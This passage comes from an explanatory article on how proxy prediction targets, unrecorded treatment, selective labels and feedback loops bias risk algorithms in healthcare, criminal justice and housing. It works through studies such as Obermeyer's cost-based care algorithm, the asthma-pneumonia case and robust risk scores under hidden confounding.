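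Cost was nevertheless a defensible choice. Insurance data record it well, the programme aimed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. Obermeyer and colleagues answer that these programmes do not reduce total costs. They mainly prevent medical crises but increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system concerned only with money would therefore do better to predict the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

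The programme is meant to help patients, and need is itself a proxy for how much it would help them. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but to test that assumption they would have to estimate the programme's effect on each patient. An algorithm that predicted need perfectly could still give places to people whom extra nursing does not help.

### Retraining on other targets

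Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, changing only the prediction target. The first three columns of figures below show the share of each outcome accounted for by patients in the top 3% of scores. The last column shows the share of those patients who were Black.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
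| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions captured about 40% more of those conditions than the cost model did. It was nearly as good at finding avoidable costs, and it almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for help. The three models look like reasonable alternatives on the usual performance measures, but they differ much more in who receives help.

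Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They tested the new target only on existing data, and in 2019 they were still planning to add it to a later version of the product.

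### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Developers who cannot change the target still have to choose inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that including every available input can be a mistake when the target is a proxy. Developers are usually advised to include them all, on the grounds that a model can ignore any that do not help.

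Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model, and Z an input that the developer might add. With unlimited data, the simple model predicts S = E[Y′ | X] and the complex model predicts C = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Let D = C − S be the change in a person's prediction when the developer adds Z. Averaging C over everyone with the same X gives S, so D averages zero at each value of X.

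For one person, the two models' squared errors against the true outcome differ by

(C − Y)² − (S − Y)² = D² + 2DS − 2DY.

The middle term averages zero, because S is the same for everyone who shares X and D averages zero among them. For the same reason, the average of DY equals the average covariance of C and Y among people who share X. This gives their Theorem 1:

E[(C − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = E[D²] − 2E[Cov(C, Y | X)].

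Adding Z reduces the model's squared error on the proxy by the same E[D²]. So if the covariance is zero or negative, adding Z increases the squared error on the true outcome by at least that much. A developer who checks the model only against the proxy will see an improvement, even though the model has become worse at predicting the true outcome.

The condition is easier to apply when the complex model is linear in Z, so that C = f(X) + cZ. Let b be the slope of the true outcome on Z among people with the same X. The difference in error becomes

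c(c − 2b) · E[Var(Z | X)].

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues state that adding Z always does harm when b is zero or has the opposite sign to c. The formula also covers weak relationships of the same sign. If c is positive, adding Z makes predictions of the true outcome worse whenever b is less than half of c. An input can therefore be a real sign of need or risk and still make predictions worse, because it predicts the proxy much more strongly than the true outcome.

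The exception is when the proxy equals the true outcome plus random noise that is independent of the outcome and of all the inputs. Then D is the change that Z would bring to the best prediction of the true outcome, the average covariance equals E[D²], and the difference in error is −E[D²], so adding Z reduces the error or leaves it unchanged. The usual advice is therefore sound for a target that is merely imprecise, but it fails under label bias.

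### Arrests and neighbourhoods

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple model of crime. A person's past behaviour influences later behaviour, and behaviour at each date influences arrests at that date. Arrests also depend on how heavily police patrol the person's neighbourhood. The developer wants to predict later behaviour but has to train on later arrests. The developer must decide whether to add neighbourhood to a model that already uses past arrests.

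Two people can have the same arrest record when only one of them lives in a heavily policed area. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer of them. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests therefore gives the higher score to the person who is less likely to offend.

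The model's equations give the size of the effect when every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, and each of the other effects is 0.4, the value the researchers use. Among people with the same past arrests, one extra unit of policing raises the complex model's prediction by 0.37, while expected behaviour falls by 0.08. The complex model predicts later arrests better than the simpler model, with a mean squared error of 0.84 against 0.95, but it predicts later behaviour worse, with an error of 1.14 against 0.98. A model that had no information about anyone and predicted the average for everyone would predict behaviour better than the complex model, with an error of 1.

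The result reverses when neighbourhood has a strong enough effect on behaviour. To see how this might affect a real risk assessment, the researchers used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted re-arrest from age and number of past arrests. A second model also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody had recorded the true rate of reoffending, so the researchers simulated it under a range of assumptions about how it varied between districts.

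The model without location ranked people better whenever the simulation gave those arrested in heavily policed districts a lower chance of reoffending than others of the same age and arrest record. The model with location did better once their chance was sufficiently higher than the others'. The real arrest data cannot show which assumption is right, but evidence from outside police records can help. The researchers cite work in Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who delivered drugs, and found that the concentration of police led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered them. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that ticket rates varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped.

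### A test on patient data

Health data allow a more direct test, because they contain both a proxy and a reasonable measure of the true target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future medical costs from the dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. The complex model used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, while the simple one used only the 128 that described current health. For each model, the researchers counted how many of the patients it would enrol had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

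The simple model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Past spending is a strong predictor of future spending, including the part that depends on access to care. Without past spending as an input, the model's predictions relied on the part of cost that comes from illness, which is the part the programme is meant to address.

The test has two limitations. The released dataset is synthetic, built to resemble the hospital's records while protecting patients' privacy. Because the simple model dropped past costs and demographic variables together, the comparison does not show which of them caused the harm.

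The playbook advises organisations to focus on the target rather than the inputs, because a model trained to predict a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it has. The patient data support a weaker version of that advice. Changing the target is the better remedy, but when a developer has to use a proxy, the choice of inputs changes how much its bias affects patients. Including race as an input can therefore help in a model that predicts cancer, where the recorded outcome is close to the true one, and do harm in a model that predicts cost.

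### Labels that depend on who was tested

A prediction target can be incomplete even when it has the right name. Many hospital models predict whether a patient has a condition such as sepsis, and developers take the labels from laboratory tests. If a doctor never ordered the test, developers usually label the patient as not having the condition. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) examine what happens when doctors test some groups less often than others, which they call disparate censorship.

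Suppose that the test is accurate and that the decision to order it depends only on a patient's recorded inputs x and group a. Then

P(recorded as ill | x, a) = P(ill | x, a) × P(tested | x, a).

If two groups both have a true risk of 20%, but doctors test 90% of one and 60% of the other, the recorded rates are 18% and 12%. A model that can distinguish the groups will learn to predict a lower risk for the second. Doctors who rely on its scores may then order even fewer tests for that group, which would further distort the next round of training data.

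Chang and colleagues distinguish disparate censorship from *undertesting*, in which doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Different overall testing rates may only reflect different needs. Undertesting causes harm when it leaves cases undiagnosed.

Even then, it does not always make a model perform worse for one group. If the groups have the same inputs and the same relationship between inputs and illness, the model cannot tell them apart, so it ranks patients equally well in both. In the example above, with groups of equal size, the model would estimate everyone's risk at 15%, which is 5 percentage points too low for both groups.

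When one group's inputs indicate higher risk, the effect of undertesting depends on which group is undertested. In simulations with ten inputs, Chang and colleagues raised the level of risk at which doctors tested the higher-risk group, and the gap in ranking accuracy between the groups grew. When they undertested the lower-risk group instead, the gap within groups stayed at or below 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking. The higher-risk group contains most of the true cases, so undertesting that group removes more of what the model needs to learn.

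Errors can also arise when an illness looks different in different groups, as heart attacks can in women and men. If doctors use the signs typical of men to decide whom to test, they may miss women at high risk as well as those at moderate risk, and a model trained on the recorded cases will rank women's risk incorrectly. These simulations all assume that the inputs determine illness exactly, which makes the conditions for equal performance easier to meet than in a hospital.

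To see whether testing rates differ in practice, the researchers compared 337,630 hospital admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database from a Boston hospital. Black patients were less likely to have blood counts, blood cultures, chest X-rays and several other common tests. The comparison did not hold patients' risk constant, so it establishes disparate censorship but not that Black patients were undertested. Developers who treat untested patients as healthy are still making an assumption that affects the two groups differently.

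### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

A prediction target based on experts' judgements can also be incomplete. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from visible signs on an X-ray, using a scale that dates from 1957. Black patients and patients with lower incomes or less education report more pain than others with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may leave out some of the damage that causes pain.

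Emma Pierson and colleagues tested these explanations in 2021 by training a neural network to predict patients' own reports of pain, scored for each knee. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes the data, which came from a long-running US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on X-rays from 2,877 people and evaluated it on another 1,295 people.

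They measured the racial gap as the coefficient d in a regression of the form

pain = a + d · group + s · severity.

If a measure of severity captures the reason for the gap, adding it to the regression should shrink d. The radiologists' grade accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 43% for the network's score. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. If the grade misses damage to the knee, the coefficient on race has omitted-variable bias.

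The result suggests that much of the unexplained pain comes from inside the knee. This interpretation holds only if the network measured damage and did not merely infer patients' race from the images, the way networks can infer sex from brain scans. More than half of the racial gap also remained unexplained. The choice of training patients also mattered, as networks trained without Black patients, or without lower-income or less-educated patients, did worse than networks trained on equally large but more diverse sets.

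Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that what the standard grade misses affects how doctors treat pain in underserved groups. Doctors may offer less treatment to a patient whose X-ray looks mild. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would have missed the same things, and it would have scored well in a comparison with radiologists because its grades matched theirs.

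### When nobody can measure the true target

Developers use proxies because the quantity they want is usually missing from the data. No database has a column for health need, and reported pain is an imperfect measure of what a patient feels. Replacing cost with chronic conditions arguably only exchanges one proxy for another.

The playbook accepts this point and recommends checking a score against several measures with different weaknesses. In the care-management case, these measures were diagnoses, blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia, and most of them agreed. Their agreement is less reassuring if they share a flaw, and poor access to care could distort them all because each requires the patient to see a doctor. But poor access would tend to hide illness among Black patients, so the true difference in need would be larger than the measured one, and the finding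 of bias would still hold.

A developer can also measure the true target for some people. One of the playbook's partners wanted to find patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The usual method would have treated everyone without a blood sugar result as healthy. The partner instead trained its model only on tested patients, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home-testing kits to the untested people with the highest scores. Tested patients may differ from untested ones in ways the model's inputs do not capture, and the kit results would reveal such differences. Early results suggested that the model was disproportionately finding patients of colour and people in lower-income neighbourhoods.

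Zanger-Tishler and colleagues likewise suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample. Even if the sample is too small to train a model, it may be large enough to show which inputs do harm. Where that is impossible, they recommend a form of sensitivity analysis that simulates the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions, as they did for reoffending.

In a hiring audit study, researchers send out fictitious applications and compare the responses. Because they write the applications, they can make two candidates equally qualified and vary only a detail such as the name. *The Illusion of Fairness* (2025) proposes using such studies to evaluate corrections for bias in hiring models. Researchers have typically tested those corrections on convenience samples, where employers' past decisions may have biased the labels.

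The objection still mostly holds in criminal justice. Many offences never come to the attention of the police, and no test can reveal them. A developer who trains a model on arrests has to rely on assumptions about policing that the data cannot confirm. This difficulty does not make arrests a better measure of crime, but it is a reason to use the resulting scores cautiously or not at all.

### How to audit the choice of target

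The playbook sets out a procedure that an organisation can follow without knowing how an algorithm works internally:

1. List every algorithm in use, including simple scoring rules, and ask staff which decisions each one informs.
2. For each algorithm, write down what it should predict to support that decision and what it actually predicts.
3. Check whether people with the same score have the same average value of the actual target in each group.
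4. Plot the best available measure of the true target against the score, with a separate line for each group, and compare the groups at the threshold where the decision is made.
5. Retrain the model on a target closer to the true one and repeat the comparison. If that is impossible, collect better data or stop using the algorithm.

The care-management algorithm passed the third step, the usual accuracy check, but failed the fourth. Much of the work is in the second step, because staff may not know what a purchased tool predicts. In the playbook's example, a manager describes a product as a "risk engine", and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts cost.

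The playbook lists several other mismatches. Clinics use models of missed appointments to plan their schedules, but the records do not separate patients who chose not to come from those who could not get there. Models meant to predict new disease often predict whether a billing code will appear, which depends on the doctor, the hospital and the patient's insurance. Emergency departments rank patients partly by the resources they are likely to use, which vary with race and insurance as well as urgency.

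In the emergency case, the auditors asked doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss, and translated the list into diagnoses and test results. They found that the existing ranking caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. They also changed the measure of error to suit the decision. An unnecessary rapid assessment does little harm, whereas a missed emergency can be fatal, so they gave most weight to missed cases. For the care-management programme, where giving one patient a place denies it to another, they had used calibration.

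The procedure depends on choosing the right groups to compare. An auditor who compares patients by race will find an error caused by poor access only to the extent that access differs by race. The playbook therefore recommends asking a wide range of people where they suspect bias, and considering geography, language and combinations of characteristics.

### What the law asks of developers

Courts were examining proxies long before machine learning. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for guards. The prison system said the rule selected for strength, but it had not tested applicants' strength, and the rule excluded far more women than men. The playbook compares this rule to algorithms that use a convenient substitute for what an employer or hospital wants to know.

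Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* proposes a regulatory test based on this idea. Regulators would ask what information an algorithm should ideally provide, then check whether it provides that information accurately, both overall and for protected groups. They would need only the algorithm's scores and some data on the true outcome, so companies would not have to reveal how their models work.

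Existing rules are less direct. The US health department's 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars federally funded health providers and insurers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Because that search covers inputs and not prediction targets, it would have flagged the care-management algorithm for using age and sex, but not for the racial bias that came from predicting cost.

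Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer. Providers of high-risk systems trained on data must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, examine the data for possible biases, and identify gaps that prevent compliance with the Act. A developer who followed Article 10 would therefore have to state that it was using cost as a stand-in for need. The article does not explicitly require the next step in the playbook's audit, which is to compare the scores with a separate measure of need. Most high-risk systems originally had to comply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for many of them.

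## The case that past treatment and human judgement are the missing causes

Death is one of the clearest prediction targets in medicine. Hospitals record it reliably, and unlike cost or re-arrest, it is not a proxy for something else. But a model that predicts deaths accurately can still mislead a doctor, because other doctors had already treated the patients in its training data. A low predicted risk may mean that a patient is only mildly ill, or that similar patients are very ill but usually receive treatment that works.

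Some statisticians and computer scientists see past treatment decisions as the most serious omission from the data. Records show what happened under the care people received, but anyone choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen under each option. The people who made those decisions also acted on things they saw but did not write down, so even a developer who adds treatment to the data may not know why some people received it and others did not.

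### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 probability of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team nevertheless judged the neural networks too risky to use on real patients.

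The warning came from a less accurate program that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, even though doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner.

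The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the team knew several ways to correct it. The team still rejected the networks because it could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then have recommended sending them home.

Caruana points out that the asthma prediction is right for some purposes. An insurer setting aside money for future care wants to know how many patients will survive if hospitals keep treating them as they do now, and a model that gives asthma patients a lower risk predicts this more accurately. But a doctor deciding whom to admit wants to know what would happen without admission, and a doctor who relied on the same prediction would send home the patients who most need a bed.

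Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs:

g(E[Y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j),

where g converts a probability to log-odds. Because each f_j depends on one input, a doctor can look at its graph and see how that input changes the predicted risk. The model ranked patients slightly better than a random forest did (0.858 against 0.846). It reproduced the asthma pattern and revealed two more that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care.

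A developer can correct such a model by setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting asthma from the data before training would not work as well, because the model could then assign part of asthma's effect to correlated inputs such as wheezing. But a doctor must already know that the curve is wrong, and must also supply the size of the correction because the records do not contain it.

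### Risk under a stated treatment

Statisticians express the difference between the insurer's question and the doctor's with *potential outcomes*. Let T be 1 if a person receives a treatment and 0 if not. Y¹ is the outcome the person would have with the treatment, and Y⁰ is the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome under whatever mixture of treatments similar people received. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs E[Y⁰ | X], E[Y¹ | X] or both.

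Splitting each average into treated and untreated people, and cancelling the part for the untreated, gives the error that results from using one in place of the other:

E[Y⁰ | X] − E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y⁰ − Y¹ | X, T = 1].

The right-hand side is the share of people who received the treatment multiplied by its average benefit to them. Suppose that 30% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home and 5% in intensive care, and that hospitals give intensive care to a random 90% of them. The recorded death rate is then 7.5%. This understates the risk at home by 22.5 percentage points, which is 0.9 times the 25-point benefit of intensive care. The error is close to zero for patients whom doctors rarely treat or whom treatment helps little, and largest for those whom doctors treat often and successfully. An ordinary audit would not find it, because the model's predicted death rate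 for asthma patients matches the recorded 7.5%.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, show how widespread the confusion is. Many developers ignore treatment altogether, which produces what they call the risk "under current care". In the United Kingdom, doctors use QRISK3, a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, to help decide who should start taking statins. Its developers did not account for people who began taking statins during the follow-up period. A person can therefore have a low score because similar people later received the drug that the score is supposed to help allocate. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, likewise finds that most available models in that field estimate prognosis under observed care and should not guide the choice of treatment.

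Adding treatment as an input does not necessarily help. PREDICT, a cardiovascular model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes blood pressure medication. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes this medication, van Geloven and colleagues obtained a five-year risk of 15%. When they changed only the medication entry, to "no", the predicted risk fell to 11%. The model lacks earlier diagnoses of high blood pressure, which lead doctors to prescribe the medication and also raise the risk of heart disease, so the lower figure does not show that she would be safer without the medication. Training only on people who do not take it would again give about 11%, because they are healthier in ways that the inputs do not capture.

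Developers nevertheless restrict their data in this way. One review covered 58 studies of models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Extra inputs can also hide part of an effect. A study of more than 17 million British adults found a lower rate of death from COVID-19 among smokers, after adjusting for respiratory disease and other conditions. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so the adjustment probably removed some of smoking's harm from the estimate. The researchers had warned against a causal reading, but policymakers in France nearly left smokers out of measures to shield people at high risk.

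The ordinary approach of changing an input in a non-causal model does not always fail. *Making predictions under interventions*, a 2024 study that used the New Zealand cohort, compared several ways of predicting risk under an intervention, and this approach often gave results in line with those of causal methods. But in the blood pressure example, which comes from the same country's records, the result points in the wrong direction. A developer would need outside evidence, such as a trial, to know which case applies.

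### Jumps at round numbers

Unrecorded treatment sometimes appears in the data as a sudden drop in the death rate. Suppose that the risk of death without treatment rises smoothly with a blood test result and reaches 10% at a reading of 100. Doctors give everyone at or above 100 a drug that halves the risk. The recorded death rate will then be about 10% just below 100 and 5% just above it, so a patient with a reading of 101 will appear safer than one with a reading of 99. A hospital that used this curve to decide who needed the drug would stop giving it to patients just above 100, whom the drug was protecting.

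Treatment guidelines often change at round numbers, where the body itself seldom changes abruptly. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues therefore interpret jumps in risk at round-number thresholds as signs of unrecorded treatment. They interpret reversed risk curves the same way, meaning curves that fall where they should rise according to medical knowledge. The asthma pattern is a reversal of this kind for an input with only two values. A jump can also be used to estimate the treatment's effect, since patients just above and just below a threshold should otherwise be similar.

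The pneumonia model has two small jumps in risk, at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect changes in people's activity, insurance and readiness to seek care after retirement at around 65. They suggest that the second may arise because doctors consciously or unconsciously treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump is less certain because the estimates vary more at that age, and they propose checking whether it recurs in other samples. If treatment explains these increases in risk, the patients received less of it or received it later.

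The form of the model affects whether anyone notices the jumps. Smooth curves fitted to the same data missed detail that more flexible curves had picked up. Neural networks may contain similar jumps, but nobody can see them by looking at a graph.

An odd curve can have a cause other than treatment. The pneumonia model's curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and no patient had a recorded value in that range. Staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero, the value for 91% of patients. Treatment can also affect outcomes without producing a jump in the curve. A doctor who weighs ten signs and a patient's appearance does not apply a threshold to any one of them, so a smooth curve is poor evidence that treatment had no effect.

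### When only some outcomes are visible

In other settings, the decision determines whether there is an outcome to record. A lender sees repayments only from people who received loans. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) names this situation. Its main example is bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether that defendant will fail to return.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses bail to study whether machine learning can improve on human decisions. Judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release someone, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. But the data come from earlier judges' decisions. If judges jail defendants who seem dangerous for reasons that are not in the file, such as their behaviour in court, the defendants they release will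 be safer than their files suggest. A model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk of jailed defendants with similar files. It may recommend releasing them, and nobody can check that recommendation against what they would have done, because they were jailed.

Differences between judges can partly make up for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, which courts had assigned to 268 judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released many more than others. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate in that judge's cases would show the average risk of all defendants. No judge did, so the researchers plotted misconduct among released defendants against each judge's release rate and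 extended the line to 100%. Suppose judges who release 60% of defendants see misconduct in 20% of released cases, and judges who release 80% see it in 25%. A straight line through those points gives an estimated rate of 30% for all defendants.

Arnold and colleagues then trained a model on released defendants, without race as an input. At the city's actual release rate of 73%, the model recommended releasing white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. When calculated only from released defendants, this gap was 1.2 points smaller, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Selective labels therefore had little effect on this measure in New York.

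That result limits the causal critique, but its scope is narrow. It concerns an average difference between two groups, not the score's accuracy for defendants whom judges jailed because of something they saw. New York judges also released nearly three-quarters of defendants, so most outcomes were visible. Researchers would have to extrapolate much further where decision-makers select only a few people. Because misconduct includes re-arrest, the method also does not correct any label bias in arrests.

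### Training against the worst case

Without something like random assignment to judges, a developer can still consider how much the hidden information could matter. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) designs the risk score to account for this. Its main example is homelessness services, where agencies use survey answers to decide who should receive scarce housing. The survey has no question about domestic violence, but a caseworker may learn about a person's history of it in conversation and give that person priority.

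Suppose that half of the people with a certain set of answers have such a history. Without housing, 60% of people with the history would return to homelessness, compared with 20% of the others, so the average risk is 40%. Caseworkers house 80% of the people with the history and 20% of the rest. Only one in five of the unhoused people then has the history, and 28% of the unhoused return to homelessness. A model trained on the unhoused would predict a 28% risk for everyone with these answers, which is 12 points too low on average and 32 points too low for people with the history.

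The method of Edmonds and colleagues starts by fixing the target as the risk without treatment, Y⁰, for everyone. The records contain Y⁰ only for untreated people, so the next step is to make those people represent the whole population. *Inverse propensity weighting* does this by giving each untreated person a weight of one divided by their probability of going untreated. Let U be the hidden information and p_β(Y | X) the probability that a score with coefficients β assigns to the outcome that occurred. Then

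E[log p_β(Y⁰ | X)] = P(T = 0) × E[log p_β(Y | X) / P(T = 0 | X, U) | T = 0].

The left side measures how well the score would fit if everyone had gone untreated, and the right side uses only people who actually went untreated. In the housing example, the correct weights are 1/0.2 = 5 for unhoused people with the history and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the others, which restore the average to 40%. A developer who does not know U can estimate only P(T = 0 | X), which is 0.5 for everyone with these answers, so every weight is 2 and the estimate stays at 28%.

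Edmonds and colleagues therefore treat the true probability, Z, as unknown but bounded. They use the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006:

1/Γ ≤ [e(X) / (1 − e(X))] × [(1 − Z) / Z] ≤ Γ, where e(X) = P(T = 0 | X).

Hidden information can change a person's odds of going untreated by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example, the odds are 1 according to the survey, but 1/4 for people with the history and 4 for the rest, so Γ must be at least 4. If Γ is 4, any weight between 1.25 and 5 is possible.

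Further conditions exclude the many sets of weights that are within these limits but contradict the data. The weights must scale the untreated group up to the size of the population and reproduce the population's recorded characteristics. Suppose two groups are equally common and half of each goes untreated. Weights of 2.5 for one group and 1.5 for the other correctly average 2, but they would turn an even split into 62.5% and 37.5%. An optional condition, *historical rationality*, assumes that past decision-makers used their extra information to favour people at higher risk, on average.

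Training then becomes a contest between the score and the weights. The developer chooses the coefficients that do best under whichever permitted weights w are worst for them:

max over β of min over w of Σ w_i log p_β(y_i | x_i), summed over untreated people.

For the people in the housing example, Γ = 4 permits any average risk from 28% to 55%. Without historical rationality, the range would start at 17.5%. The score with the best worst case is the permitted value nearest to 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict, so the score is 50%. With Γ = 2, the range ends at 42%, which becomes the score. The true average is 40%, so in this case the smaller bound gives a more accurate score even though it understates the confounding.

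### How well the robust scores perform

No dataset contains both the hidden information and everyone's outcome without treatment, so the researchers built semi-synthetic ones. They took 15 public datasets with known outcomes and invented a treatment policy for each. They used the outcome itself as the hidden confounder, with an adjustable strength γ. If two people had identical records but different outcomes, their odds of going untreated differed by a factor of e^(2γ).

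The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates. The doubly robust method combines weighting with direct prediction and assumes no hidden confounding. The last two rows show the lowest error across four values of Γ.

| Method | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weights | 0.061 | 0.146 | 0.201 | 0.253 |
| Doubly robust | 0.066 | 0.139 | 0.187 | 0.235 |
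| Worst case, odds bound and overall scale only | 0.094 | 0.132 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Worst case, all conditions | 0.074 | 0.119 | 0.145 | 0.167 |

Edmonds and colleagues report that their method reduced calibration error by up to 28.9% compared with traditional benchmarks and up to 9.8% compared with the state of the art (the third row). The 28.9% is the fall from 0.235 to 0.167 at γ = 2, where hidden information changes the odds by a factor of about 55. At that strength, the simpler worst-case method did slightly better, and the new method predicted hardly better than a model that gives everyone a risk of 50%. The 9.8% is the fall from 0.132 to 0.119 at γ = 1, where the factor is about 7.

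With no hidden confounding, ordinary weighting had a lower error than any of the robust scores. The historical rationality condition can also increase error when it is false. When the researchers reversed the policy at γ = 1, so that treatment went to people at lower risk, the full method's error was 0.149, compared with 0.119 for the doubly robust method. Dropping the condition reduced the full method's error to 0.111.

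Even a perfect correction would leave much of the concentrated error in place, because it fixes only the average for people who gave the same answers. In the housing example, it would give all of these people a risk of 40%, which is still 20 points too low for those with a history of domestic violence. To identify them, an agency would have to ask about that history or let a caseworker adjust the score.

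### Predictions that make themselves come true

Once a hospital or agency uses a score, the score affects the next set of records. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive ECMO. The hospital withholds the treatment from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which includes stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure.

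Suppose that 14% of these patients survive with ECMO and 5% without it, and that a third of them received it in the past. Their recorded survival rate is 8%, so the hospital stops offering them ECMO, and survival falls to 5%. The outcome appears to confirm the hospital's decision, and a model retrained on the new records will predict an even lower chance of survival. Yet if the hospital had offered ECMO to all of them, 14% would have survived, which is above the hospital's threshold. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases. Monitoring the model's accuracy after deployment would not reveal the harm, because the patients die at about the predicted rate.

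The opposite can happen when a high score leads to effective treatment. If doctors respond to a warning and the patient survives, the warning looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on these outcomes may then rate such patients as low risk. This is the asthma problem again, except that here the earlier model's warnings prompted the treatment.

A prediction can spoil the evidence even when it does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change what happens from "operative" ones that change only how it happens. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction was right, but the death does not show whether treatment would have worked. Doctors cannot tell from the record whether the prediction changed the outcome.

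*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients who were treated despite a poor prognosis. This would weaken the loop but bring back the problem of hidden information. Doctors who override a score usually have a reason, such as that the patient looks stronger than the chart suggests, so the patients they treat may do better than others with the same score would have done if treated.

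### Assumptions that the data cannot check

Critics object that causal methods replace one unknown with another. To estimate the risk under a stated treatment from ordinary records, a developer has to assume that the data include every factor that affected both the treatment and the outcome. van Geloven and colleagues ask developers to state and justify this assumption, but developers cannot confirm it from the same records. Edmonds and colleagues relax the assumption, but their method requires a value for Γ, which has to come from experts. In their experiments, they knew how strong the confounding was because they had created it. A housing agency would have to guess, and a bad guess can make the score less accurate.

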